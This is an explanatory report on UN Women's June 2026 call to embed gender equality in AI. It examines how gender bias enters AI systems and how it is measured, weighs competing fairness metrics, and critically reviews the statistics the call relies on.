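# UN Women's 2026 call to build gender equality into every stage of AI

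## What did UN Women ask for, and what led up to it?

UN Women is the United Nations entity for gender equality and the empowerment of women. In late June 2026 it published a short statement on artificial intelligence, two weeks before governments, companies and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The statement, *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, opens with evidence of gender bias in AI systems. It ends with a demand that gender equality, and the rights and experiences of women and girls, be included at every stage of the AI lifecycle: "development, deployment, and governance".

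UN Women based its demand on six points. The first is that generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request) now does much of the everyday work in marketing, so choices about who appears in an advertisement, and in what role, are made quickly and with little human checking. The second is that large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, tend to link women with home and family and men with business and salary. UN Women attributed this to decades of unequal representation in the training material. The third is online abuse, including deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that use AI to show real people doing or saying things they did not. The fourth and fifth are that women hold a minority of AI jobs and that, outside the AI industry, they are more likely than men to hold jobs at high risk of automation. Finally, UN Women argued that companies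 have a financial reason to act, because brands that avoid gender stereotypes in their advertising sell more.

UN Women directed its call at decision-makers in governments, in companies and among the experts who research and develop AI, and wrote that the choice lies with them. It added that a good outcome depends on the knowledge of women and girls from diverse contexts and of the civil society organisations that work with them. It did not name a particular government, company or regulator, or set a deadline or target.

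UN Women had issued its call by Monday 22 June 2026, at least nine days before Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July. Carmo wrote in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, a story for the UN's own news service, that UN Women had issued its warning "on Monday", and a republished copy, Global Issues' *AI is getting women wrong, the cost is growing* (2026), is dated Monday 22 June. IPS published the full text a day later as *AI is Already Rewriting Reality for Billions of People* (2026). It was labelled "Opinion" but had the contact address of UN Women's media team at the foot, so UN Women sent it out as press material. The Global Dialogue then took place on 6 and 7 July, and the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency ITU runs, took place from 7 to 10 July.

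### What the terms mean

The AI lifecycle runs from choosing a problem and gathering data, through training and testing a model, to releasing, using, monitoring and eventually withdrawing it. In UN Women's wording, "development" covers the early stages and "deployment" the later ones. "Governance" refers to laws, standards and company rules, which can apply at any stage. The statement does not break the lifecycle down further, so it leaves open who should do what, and when.

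Gender bias in AI is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays people according to gender. A June 2024 explainer from UN Women includes an example of each kind. Beyza Doğuç, an artist in Ankara, asked a generative AI system for a story about a doctor and a nurse. The system made the doctor male and the nurse female, and further prompts brought more stereotypical roles, which is bias in portrayal. In the same explainer, Natacha Sangwa, a student from Rwanda, said that women often get inaccurate answers from AI tools for diagnosing illness because the tools do not account for symptoms that may present differently in women. Her concern is bias in treatment, which can harm individual patients. A model could do badly on one kind and reasonably well on the other, so a statement that a system "shows gender bias" is not very informative unless it specifies which kind was measured.

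A gender-responsive policy takes account of the different situations of women and men and includes measures to address them. A policy that only mentions women does not qualify. UN Women draws this distinction when it reports that, of 138 countries, 24 have national AI strategies that refer to gender and 18 have strategies with substantive gender-responsive provisions.

The 2026 call essentially applies gender mainstreaming, an older and broader idea, to AI. Mainstreaming means considering the effects on women and men in every decision, not only in separate programmes for women. It is already the official approach within the UN. UN Women's *UN system coordination* explains that the General Assembly has called on all parts of the organisation to promote gender equality within their own mandates. Just as a ministry would consider gender when writing a budget, an AI developer would consider it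 when choosing training data.

### Why the call binds nobody

The General Assembly created UN Women in July 2010 by merging four smaller UN bodies that worked on women's issues. UN Women lists three main roles for itself: supporting the intergovernmental bodies that draw up global standards, helping countries put those standards into practice, and coordinating the UN's own work on gender equality. According to UN Women's *Intergovernmental support*, member states set the standards, while UN Women supplies research, evidence and examples of good practice. It gives technical and financial support only to countries that request it.

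None of this gives UN Women the power to make rules. It is a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly under Article 22 of the UN Charter (UNFPA and UN Women, 2026). In most matters the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, and UN Women has no greater authority over them. It has even less authority over private companies. It can invite them into partnerships and publish guidance for them, but it cannot inspect an AI model or fine a developer.

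UN Women wanted to influence the Global Dialogue, which United Nations (2026) described as a platform where governments and others discuss international cooperation and share best practices. The Dialogue was not going to write binding rules either. It originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024, and a later General Assembly resolution set it up. So for the call to lead to any actual change, a government delegation has to take up the idea, carry it home and turn it into law or procurement rules, or a company has to adopt it voluntarily.

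UN Women had revenue of $619 million in 2023 and 3,789 personnel, about four-fifths of them in country and regional offices, according to MOPAN, a network of donor countries that assesses international organisations. Those offices give it access to the ministries that write AI strategies. But its money comes mainly from governments, and its future was in doubt when it made the call. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed merging it with UNFPA, the UN's agency for population and reproductive health. An assessment team concluded in April 2026 that a merger was technically sound under certain conditions. More than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals asked Guterres to withdraw the plan, and the dispute was still unresolved in early September, according to Health Policy Watch's *Controversy Over Merger Between UN Women and UNFPA Continues*.

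### Earlier versions of the demand

UN Women had been making this argument for at least two years. The fullest version, much more detailed than the 2026 call, is the position paper *Placing Gender Equality at the Heart of the Global Digital Compact* (Molinier, 2024). Hélène Molinier, an adviser at UN Women, led the writing while governments were negotiating the Compact. She drew on the conclusions of the 2023 session on technology held by the Commission on the Status of Women, the main UN forum on gender equality.

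Molinier proposed that the Compact include a separate goal on gender equality, covering freedom from technology-facilitated violence (gender-based abuse that digital tools carry or worsen), equal educational and economic opportunity, and an equal voice in decisions. She also proposed that governments address gender in all the Compact's other themes, from internet access to data protection. She wanted both for accountability, because a separate goal would make the subject visible so that others could hold governments to it, while including gender in the other themes would stop it from becoming a side topic about safety or access to devices.

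On AI the paper is specific. Molinier argued that self-regulation had led many companies to ignore or underinvest in work that would make their products serve everyone equally, and that nothing stopped developers from releasing systems before they were safe. She therefore recommended:

- mandatory measures such as gender impact assessments, which are structured checks of how a system will affect women and men
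- rules requiring internal and external audits, including assessments across the life cycle of the effects on gender equality
- legal liability for harms that AI causes, and a ban on systems that fall short of baseline standards and international human rights law
- access for outsiders to probe AI models, with more money for independent research on bias

Ten governments, including Finland, Rwanda, Chile, Canada, Mexico and the United States, had by then committed to working for gender perspectives across the Compact's goals. The paper's standing is less certain than its title page suggests, because a standard notice describes its views as the authors' own and not necessarily those of UN Women. But the June 2024 explainer calls it "UN Women's position paper" and refers readers to it for concrete recommendations, so it seems fair to treat it as the organisation's position in practice.

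The explainer is gentler and written for general readers. It recommends making gender equality a goal from the moment an AI system is conceived, checking data for misrepresentation, using data that represents diverse experiences, bringing gender expertise into development and hiring more diverse teams. It also quotes Molinier's case for a global governance model that would prevent biased systems and provide redress when they cause harm.

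In January 2025 UN Women addressed companies in a short paper, *Partnering for Gender-Responsive AI*. The paper divides responsibilities more clearly than the 2026 call does. Member states govern and regulate AI, while the private sector develops responsible practices, such as removing gender bias, promoting diversity and complying with the law. UN Women wanted partnerships with business to get more women into leading roles in AI, help women entrepreneurs use the technology, narrow the gap in digital access and bring gender into AI policy and compliance. It was also building AI tools, including a prototype adviser for businesses on workplace equality. The paper's tone is cooperative, and it does not include the liability rules and bans of the year before.

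UN Women's *How AI is exacerbating technology-facilitated violence against women and girls* (2025) covered online abuse separately. At the 2025 Commission on the Status of Women, leaders and experts launched an agenda for the thirtieth anniversary of the Beijing Declaration, the 1995 agreement on women's rights. According to UNDP's *AI should not leave women behind* (2026), one of the agenda's six actions was "a digital revolution", which meant giving women and girls equal access to new technology and a part in designing it. By June 2026, UN Women was one of several groups calling for gender equality in AI. AUDRi, a civil society alliance for digital rights, published *Centering gender equality in AI* (2026) on 19 June with the Global Dialogue in mind. Days after UN Women's statement, a UN expert group on discrimination against women and girls asked the Human Rights Council for gender-responsive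 regulation of AI, according to Mullen (2026).

### What was new in 2026

Much of the 2026 text repeats material from the 2024 explainer. It opens with a study that the explainer also cited, which found gender bias in 44 per cent of 133 AI systems. The share showing both gender and racial bias was given as 25 per cent in 2024 and is now 26 per cent. Both texts put women's share of the AI workforce at 30 per cent and attribute biased systems to unrepresentative data and teams. The newer material includes the count of national AI strategies, from a 2025 UN Women study, and survey figures on AI-assisted abuse of women activists and journalists.

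The biggest addition is advertising. Two of the six points are about it, and so is one of the two statistics in the opening lines, that only 51 per cent of marketers use human oversight to test AI-made material before release. The commercial point is about as long as the two points on women's work together. This is an odd balance for a message to governments just before a conference about AI governance.

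A product launch probably prompted the call. On 22 June, the day of the UN News story, the Unstereotype Alliance (2026) presented a playbook for using generative AI in marketing at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's festival. UN Women convenes the Alliance, a network of more than 240 members, mostly companies, to remove stereotypes from advertising. The Alliance's press release uses the same two statistics that open UN Women's call, in nearly the same words. It also quotes an executive at Mars, the company that led the work on the playbook, saying something very close to the call's line about who gets seen, how they are portrayed and whose stories get told. UN Women seems to have adapted the launch material for a policy audience or written both texts from one draft.

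UN Women cites an Alliance study in which brands with inclusive advertising had short-term sales 3.46 per cent higher and long-term sales 16.26 per cent higher, and concludes that inclusive AI is "a commercial imperative". But the study was about advertisements, not AI systems. The argument may apply to a company that uses AI to make its adverts, but it gives the developer of a medical or hiring tool little reason to act, because customers may never notice the bias.

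The playbook is also the only practical tool that the call names. It sets out skills for marketers to apply from research through to media buying and testing, under the headings "Curate, Craft, Control". The core framework is free, while the full version, with case studies, is for Alliance members. The call offers nothing comparable for governments or model developers, and it leaves out the impact assessments, audits and liability rules of 2024. *Innovation and Technology*, a page from UN Women's Asia-Pacific office, does at least mention datasets, procurement and bias checks.

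Jayathma Wickramanayake, UN Women's lead on digital technologies, told Carmo that models take their bias from decades of human writing that associated women with home and family and men with business and career. She described this as "a real policy gap that was left wide open" rather than a design flaw, and as a choice that people keep making in training data, design rooms and policy documents that leave women out. Her distinction between design and policy is not sharp, because training data and design rooms are both part of design, and UN Women's own text calls bias both a design problem and a policy problem. She seems to mean that people should not expect the next software update to fix it. C-Fam, a Washington group that opposes the call, also quoted her urging technology platforms to "build gender equality from the start", but neither account reports her naming a law, test or standard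 that would close the gap.

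## How does gender bias get into an AI system, and how is it measured?

UN Women traces gender bias in language models to decades of unequal representation in the text they learn from. Developers can also introduce bias when they decide what an AI system should predict, which answers count as correct and how to adjust the system after training. Knowing where the bias came from helps in correcting it, since more balanced data will do little for a system with a badly chosen goal.

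### Where the bias comes from

A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, so it tends to do worse on people who are rare in those examples. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, whose study of 133 AI systems UN Women cites, gave some reasons why women are missing from the data. About 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone at the time, so phone data under-represented women. Medical researchers long treated the male body as the standard and left women out of trials. A diagnostic tool trained on such data could easily have the fault that Natacha Sangwa described in UN Women's 2024 explainer.

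The best-known case of missing data comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial tools that guessed from a photograph whether a person was female or male. They began with two existing collections of test photographs and found that about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 and 7.4 per cent. So they built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and in spring 2017 ran the tools on it. These were the error rates:

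| Tool | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

None of the companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer that it contained few faces like those of the darker-skinned women. They also checked whether the African portraits were worse photographs, which could have explained the results. The same pattern appeared when they looked only at the South African portraits, which were of good and consistent quality and showed people of many skin types. According to The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI*, Microsoft and IBM later improved their tools mostly by making the training data more diverse, which supports the inference. The figures describe products from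 2017, not current face analysis.

Complete data can also be biased if they record unfair decisions or an unequal workforce. Amazon's abandoned CV tool is the usual example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people who knew the project. From 2014 a team at Amazon built programs to score job applicants from one to five stars. It made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the programs neutral to those terms, but could not be sure that other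 terms would not have the same effect. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

This case is good evidence of how bias gets into a system, but rather weak evidence that applicants were harmed. People often say that the AI rejected women, which goes further than the reporting does. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Apart from the bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random.

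Most training also needs a label for each example, which somebody has to choose as the answer the system should learn to give. If a lender trains a system on past credit limits, each customer's label is the limit that an earlier process set. If that process gave women lower limits, the system learns those limits as the correct answers. Labels for gender itself raise another difficulty. The tools tested in *Gender Shades* offered only "female" and "male", and the companies did not explain whether that meant sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru had to use the same two labels, which they assigned from names, titles and appearance, and they acknowledged that this does not adequately cover transgender people.

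Deleting gender from the data may not remove bias, because other information, known as a proxy, can stand in for it. Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) note in *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that a system can infer protected characteristics from data such as browsing history. Amazon's models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Proxies also enter when developers cannot directly measure what they want to know. Gild, a hiring platform for programmers, used the time candidates spent sharing and developing code online as a measure of their contribution to their field. Smith and Rustagi argue that this penalised women, who have less time to code online because they do more unpaid care work, and who sometimes use male identities there to avoid harassment.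 They give no figure for the size of the penalty.

Training a system for the highest overall accuracy, as developers usually do, can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that two-thirds of the people in photographs of cooking are women, and that a system often cannot tell whether the person pictured is a woman or a man. It will be right most often if it guesses "woman" whenever the picture is unclear, so more than two-thirds of its answers will be "woman". *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that Zhao and colleagues found in 2017 that image models trained on gender-biased data ended up more biased than the data. A system can also have high overall accuracy while failing a small group. IBM's face tool was right about 88 per cent of the time across all the parliamentarians.

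Chatbots go through a further stage, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. The raters' assumptions about women and men can influence the model here, as can a company's instructions to avoid stereotypes. There is less evidence about this stage. Yennie Jun, who wrote The Gradient's overview, asked three generations of OpenAI's GPT models to complete sentences about what a man or a woman does for work. GPT-2 associated software engineers mostly with men, and GPT-4 mostly with women. A newer model can therefore be biased in the opposite direction from an older one, but the comparison cannot show what reversed the stereotype, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-2 in size and data as well as in having had preference training.

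Once a system is in use, its output can become training data for the next one. Smith and Rustagi give the example of translation software that turned "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish and "the nurse" into the feminine "la enfermera". Such software learns from text on the web, where people also post its translations. Smith and Rustagi do not measure how much this loop adds to the stereotyping. A hiring tool could create a tighter loop, because the people it selects become the employer's record of successful applicants. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) warned in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that a bias can also stay fixed for years, because companies often switch off learning when they release a product and nobody routinely re-examines the resulting procedure.

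### Word-association tests

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also devised the word-association test that much later research builds on. They adapted it from psychology, where researchers time people as they sort words into pairs of categories. People are faster when a pairing fits an association they already have, such as flowers with pleasant words.

The computer version works on word embeddings, in which software represents each word as a long list of numbers (300 in this case) according to the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. A standard measure called the cosine, written cos, scores the similarity of two lists from −1 to 1. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, the association score is:

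s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Let A be career words such as "salary" and "office", and B family words such as "home" and "wedding". If the name Amy had an average similarity of 0.20 with the career words and 0.30 with the family words, its score would be −0.10, which places it closer to family. The full test compares a set X of male names with a set Y of female names:

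effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested how strongly embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text associated men with careers and women with family. Using eight names for each gender, eight career words and eight family words, they found an effect size of 1.81 out of a possible 2. An online test of 38,797 people had given 0.72 for the same association. The two values can't be compared directly, because the first reflects variation between words and the second reflects variation between people.

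UN Women's complaint about language models takes the same form as this test and even uses some of the same words, such as "home" and "salary". Some of the associations such a score measures are accurate, however. In the same embeddings, how strongly each of 50 US occupations was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with women's actual share of the occupation. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore used "bias" for any such regularity and "prejudice" for the harmful ones. They argued that separating the two requires knowledge of a society and cannot be done by an algorithm.

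Outsiders usually cannot inspect the numbers inside a commercial chatbot, so Bai and colleagues created a version of the test that works through prompts. The tester gives the model a shuffled list of career and family words and asks it to assign each to one of two groups, as described in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the assignments follow the stereotype. According to the summary of Bai's results in *Could you be wrong* (2025), models that give unbiased answers to direct questions often still produce stereotyped pairings on this test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same pattern for seven models in English and Spanish. The score also depends on how the model is run. *Inference-Time Reasoning* found that some of the bias shrank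 when models reasoned before answering.

Earlier studies mostly found a weak relationship between a model's association scores and what it does in real tasks. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, found a much stronger one with a new measure. They took the probability that a model would continue a prompt about one word, such as "man", with another, such as "math", and scaled it against the probabilities of all the other words in the test. They then compared this internal measure with the text the models produced. The measure had a correlation of 0.73 with a model's ratings of 399 words for pleasantness. It also agreed fairly well with two models' judgements of whether some 800 phrases from film reviews were positive or negative.

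This is progress on the method, but it settles little about gender. The words and reviews in those comparisons mostly had nothing to do with social groups. The models were GPT-2 and two small models from the French company Mistral, all far less capable than those people use in 2026. Hodel and colleagues had also chosen their prompt wording partly by checking GPT-2's results against human associations, and they did not test a task like ranking CVs. Psychologists have a similar problem when testing people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which scores on the human test did not predict how cooperatively people behaved. A high association score is a good reason to test whether a hiring tool rejects women, but it is not evidence that it does.

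### Paired prompts and error rates

Tests with paired prompts are closer to real use. The tester writes two requests that differ only in gender, such as the same CV under the names John and Amy, and compares the responses. Bertrand and Mullainathan had already used this method to test employers for racial bias in a well-known 2004 study. They sent out nearly 5,000 CVs that differed only in the candidate's name, and those with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview than those with African American names.

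The Gradient describes two similar tests for bias in language software. For the first, Rudinger and colleagues wrote sentences in which a pronoun's gender gives no clue to the person it refers to. One program matched "his" or "their" to a surgeon, but not "her". In an example from the second test, called BBQ, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The text doesn't contain the answer, so choosing either child is a guess, and the tester counts how often the guesses follow the stereotype.

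A single pair of applicants is weak evidence of bias. Smith reports that in 2019 a credit card company gave her almost half her husband's limit, although they had the same income and debts and her credit score was slightly better. The difference is suspicious, but the company may have used other information about them, and only a large number of controlled pairs could rule that out. Test results also depend on how the prompts are worded. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) examines how gender bias in language models changes when the prompt makes the purpose of the test more or less obvious, and describes the biases as brittle. A model could therefore show little bias in an obvious test and more in ordinary use.

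If a system's answers can be checked, testers can measure bias more directly by comparing error rates between groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. The result can depend on which groups they compare. Microsoft's tool had an error rate of 10.7 per cent for women as a whole, but 1.7 per cent for lighter-skinned women and 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women. Testers also need enough people in each group and a record of each person's gender, which an organisation may have removed from its data to try to be fair.

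### Three measures of fairness

"Error rate" can mean several things, and a system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. For a hiring tool, three measures come up most often:

- Equal selection rates: the tool passes the same share of women as of men.
- Equal true-positive rates: among qualified applicants, it passes the same share of women as of men. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).
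- Equal precision: among the applicants it passes, the same share of women as of men are qualified.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. A tool passes 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones, whatever their gender.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 70 |
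| Total selected | 450 | 310 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 89% | 77% |

The employer can say that a qualified woman has the same chance of selection as a qualified man, and a critic can reply that women's selection rate is only 0.69 of men's. Both are right. The ratio falls below the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. A manager may also notice that 23 per cent of the selected women are unqualified, compared with 11 per cent of the selected men, and may start to trust the tool's female candidates less.

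Closing the gap between women and men on one measure creates or widens a gap on another. To raise precision for women to 89 per cent while still passing 240 qualified women, the tool could pass no more than 30 unqualified women, down from 70. The selection rate for women would then fall to 27 per cent, and an unqualified woman would have a 4 per cent chance of passing, compared with 10 per cent for an unqualified man. To match the men's selection rate of 45 per cent, the employer would have to take 450 women. At most 300 of them could be qualified, so precision for women could not exceed 67 per cent.

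These conflicts come from the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified (50 and 30 per cent here). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short formula. If p is the base rate, then:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people who pass. In the example, it is 10 per cent for both groups. If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for systems that give each person a probability. It sets three conditions: the probabilities are equally reliable for each group, qualified people get the same average score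 in both groups, and so do unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. Even perfect prediction would not equalise selection rates, because a perfect tool in the example would pass 500 men and 300 women.

Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. The company behind the tool replied that defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The same conflict can arise between women and men when the outcome being predicted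 is recorded more often for one than the other.

In practice the conflict is often milder than the theorem suggests. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that few organisations need exact equality, and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. With small gaps allowed and a moderate difference in base rates, they found many possible models with nearly equal precision, false-positive rates and false-negative rates, and experiments on five real datasets supported this. This finding does not cover selection rates. When true-positive and false-positive rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is the difference between those two rates multiplied by the difference in base rates. In the example, that gap is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, and a more accurate tool would widen it.

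### What this means for a demand to remove bias

A government that orders developers to remove gender bias from hiring tools has to say which measure it means and how large a gap it will tolerate. Otherwise each developer can report whichever measure its tool already passes. UN Women's call does not specify a measure. Researchers are often no clearer. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 82 per cent never gave a working definition of the word. The theorem is not a reason to leave decisions to people, because it applies equally to human decision-makers, as Kleinberg and colleagues note.

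The choice of measure depends largely on whether the record of who is "qualified" can be trusted. If it can, equal true-positive rates seem the natural requirement for a hiring tool. If assessors have underrated women, so that well over 300 women in the example are actually qualified, a tool can have equal true-positive rates according to the record and still pass over many of them. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) reports a related criticism, that this measure ignores how gender discrimination affects people's prospects before they apply. Equal selection rates do not depend on the record, which is a reason to prefer them when the record is suspect. However, they can require different standards for women and men if the difference in qualifications is real.

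None of the three measures works for bias in portrayal, because the people portrayed are neither qualified nor unqualified. If a user asks for pictures of chief executives, the developer has to decide whether the results should match the current share of women in that job, show equal numbers of women and men, or follow some other target. UN Women objects to stereotyped results but does not say which target it wants.

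## How common is gender bias in AI systems?

Nobody knows what share of AI systems have a gender bias. The figure that opens UN Women's call comes from a list of systems that people had already reported as biased, so it doesn't show how common bias is across all AI systems. Tests of individual language models are more informative. Most find some difference by gender, usually a small one, and in hiring decisions the models now tend to favour women.

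### The 44 per cent figure

According to UN Women, a study of 133 AI systems found gender bias in 44 per cent of them. The study is Smith and Rustagi's 2021 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It drew on a list of publicly reported cases of AI bias that they kept at Berkeley Haas, the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. The list then held around 133 systems, dating from 1988 onward. Of these, 59 showed gender bias, and 34 of the 59 also showed racial bias. The list included only biased systems, so 44 per cent is the share of known bias cases that involve gender.

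*Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a public list from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership, is meant to show business leaders where bias can enter an AI system and what it can lead to. Anyone can suggest a case through an online form. The list includes a system only after somebody has found a bias in it and made the finding public, so it leaves out systems that treat women and men alike and biased systems that nobody has tested.

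This selection effect makes the figure useless as a measure of how common gender bias is. Suppose organisations in one country use 10,000 AI systems, and researchers and journalists have reported bias in 133 of them, including gender bias in 59. The figure would be 44 per cent whether 100 or 9,000 of the 10,000 systems had a gender bias. It also depends on what researchers choose to look for. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers and found that 79.9 per cent dealt with gender bias and 30.2 per cent with race or ethnicity. A list drawn from published research will contain many gender cases for that reason alone.

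Smith and Rustagi correctly described their 133 systems as biased. UN Women's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality*, the explainer that the 2026 call reuses, had omitted that word by June 2024, stating only that the Berkeley centre had "analysed 133 AI systems across different industries". Global Government Forum and UN News (2026) followed UN Women's wording, so the mistake is UN Women's. UN News introduced the figure with the sentence "Evidence suggests the problem is widespread." Smith and Rustagi's article also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the figure has no bearing on the chatbots that the call is largely about.

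There is a second problem in the article, which UN Women did not pass on. Smith and Rustagi break the 59 gender-biased systems down by type of harm, but the percentages do not fit 59 systems. They fit 117 almost perfectly:

| Type of harm | Stated share | Number of systems if the total is 59 | Number of systems if the total is 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality of service | 70% | 41.3 | 81.9 |
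| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 61.5% | 36.3 | 72.0 |
| Reinforced stereotypes | 28.2% | 16.6 | 33.0 |
| Risk to physical safety | 18.8% | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| Derogatory treatment or erasure | 6.84% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Health hazards | 3.42% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

No whole number of systems out of 59 gives 61.5 or 28.2 per cent. The breakdown may describe an earlier version of the whole list, which would include systems with any kind of bias, not only gender bias. It is therefore not a sound basis for saying that 70 per cent of gender-biased AI systems give women worse service.

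A reliable estimate of how common gender bias is would require a sample of AI systems chosen without knowing their test results. The closest substitute is a count of studies in medicine. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from February 2025, found 16 studies that had tested for gender bias, of which 15 (93.7 per cent) had found it. That share may be inflated, because researchers tend to test where they expect a problem and studies that find nothing are harder to publish. Several of the 16 studies also tested models that were old by 2025.

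### The sexist sentence completions

The call's second figure is that "about 20 per cent" of language models' responses were sexist or misogynistic when the models completed sentences about a man or a woman. It comes from *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), published by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2. The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5, according to The Star's *International Women's Day* (2024).

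The 20 per cent figure comes only from Llama 2. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The woman worked as a", to complete. One of Llama 2's sentences was "The woman was regarded as the property of her husband." They tested a version of Llama 2 that had not gone through preference training, so it could continue text but did not work as a chatbot. ChatGPT had gone through that training, and more than 80 per cent of its completions were positive or neutral for every group in the test.

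It is hard to say more about the 20 per cent, because the study does not state how many completions it covers or what counted as sexist. The researchers describe measuring "regard", meaning how respectfully a sentence presents its subject, but a sentence can be negative about a woman without being sexist. It is also unclear what the prompts contained, because the researchers' summary mentions only the person's gender, while their fuller account says the prompts gave sexual identity too.

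The call's other claim about language models is that they "consistently associate" women with home and family and men with business and salary. This comes from a UNESCO word-association test of another model, OpenAI's Ada-002, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search and does not write anything. The test found a strong association between gender and family or career. The call omits that the same test found no significant association between gender and science subjects, although earlier models and human subjects had shown one.

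UN Women took one result from an untuned model and another from a model that cannot generate text, and attributed both to language models in general. The models studied were also old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, GPT-3.5 and Ada-002 from 2022, and Llama 2 from 2023. Their developers had replaced all four by June 2026.

One part of the study holds up better today, but the call does not use it. The researchers asked the chat version of Llama 2 for 1,000 stories each about boys, girls, women and men. Stories about boys more often featured treasure and the sea, while those about girls more often featured gardens and magic. Stories about women mentioned husbands more often than stories about men mentioned wives. Such stories need not contain anything offensive, so a count of sexist sentences would miss the pattern.

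### Which candidate the models choose

Amazon's abandoned CV tool marked women down, but most recent tests of language models have found that they favour women. In one of the broadest, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so a model that ignored gender would have picked the woman half the time. Over 30,690 decisions, the models picked the woman in 56.9 per cent. All 22 models favoured women, and the preference appeared in each of the 70 occupations, although for carpenters it was too small to be statistically significant. The gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and assigned each label equally often to women and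 men.

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender did. The models chose the first candidate on the page 63.5 per cent of the time. Language models had written the CVs, and the two in each pair were closely matched, so a name could affect the choice more easily than it would among real applicants of mixed quality. However, a test called JobFair used real anonymised CVs and got a similar result. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), seven of the ten models JobFair tested were biased against men in at least one industry.

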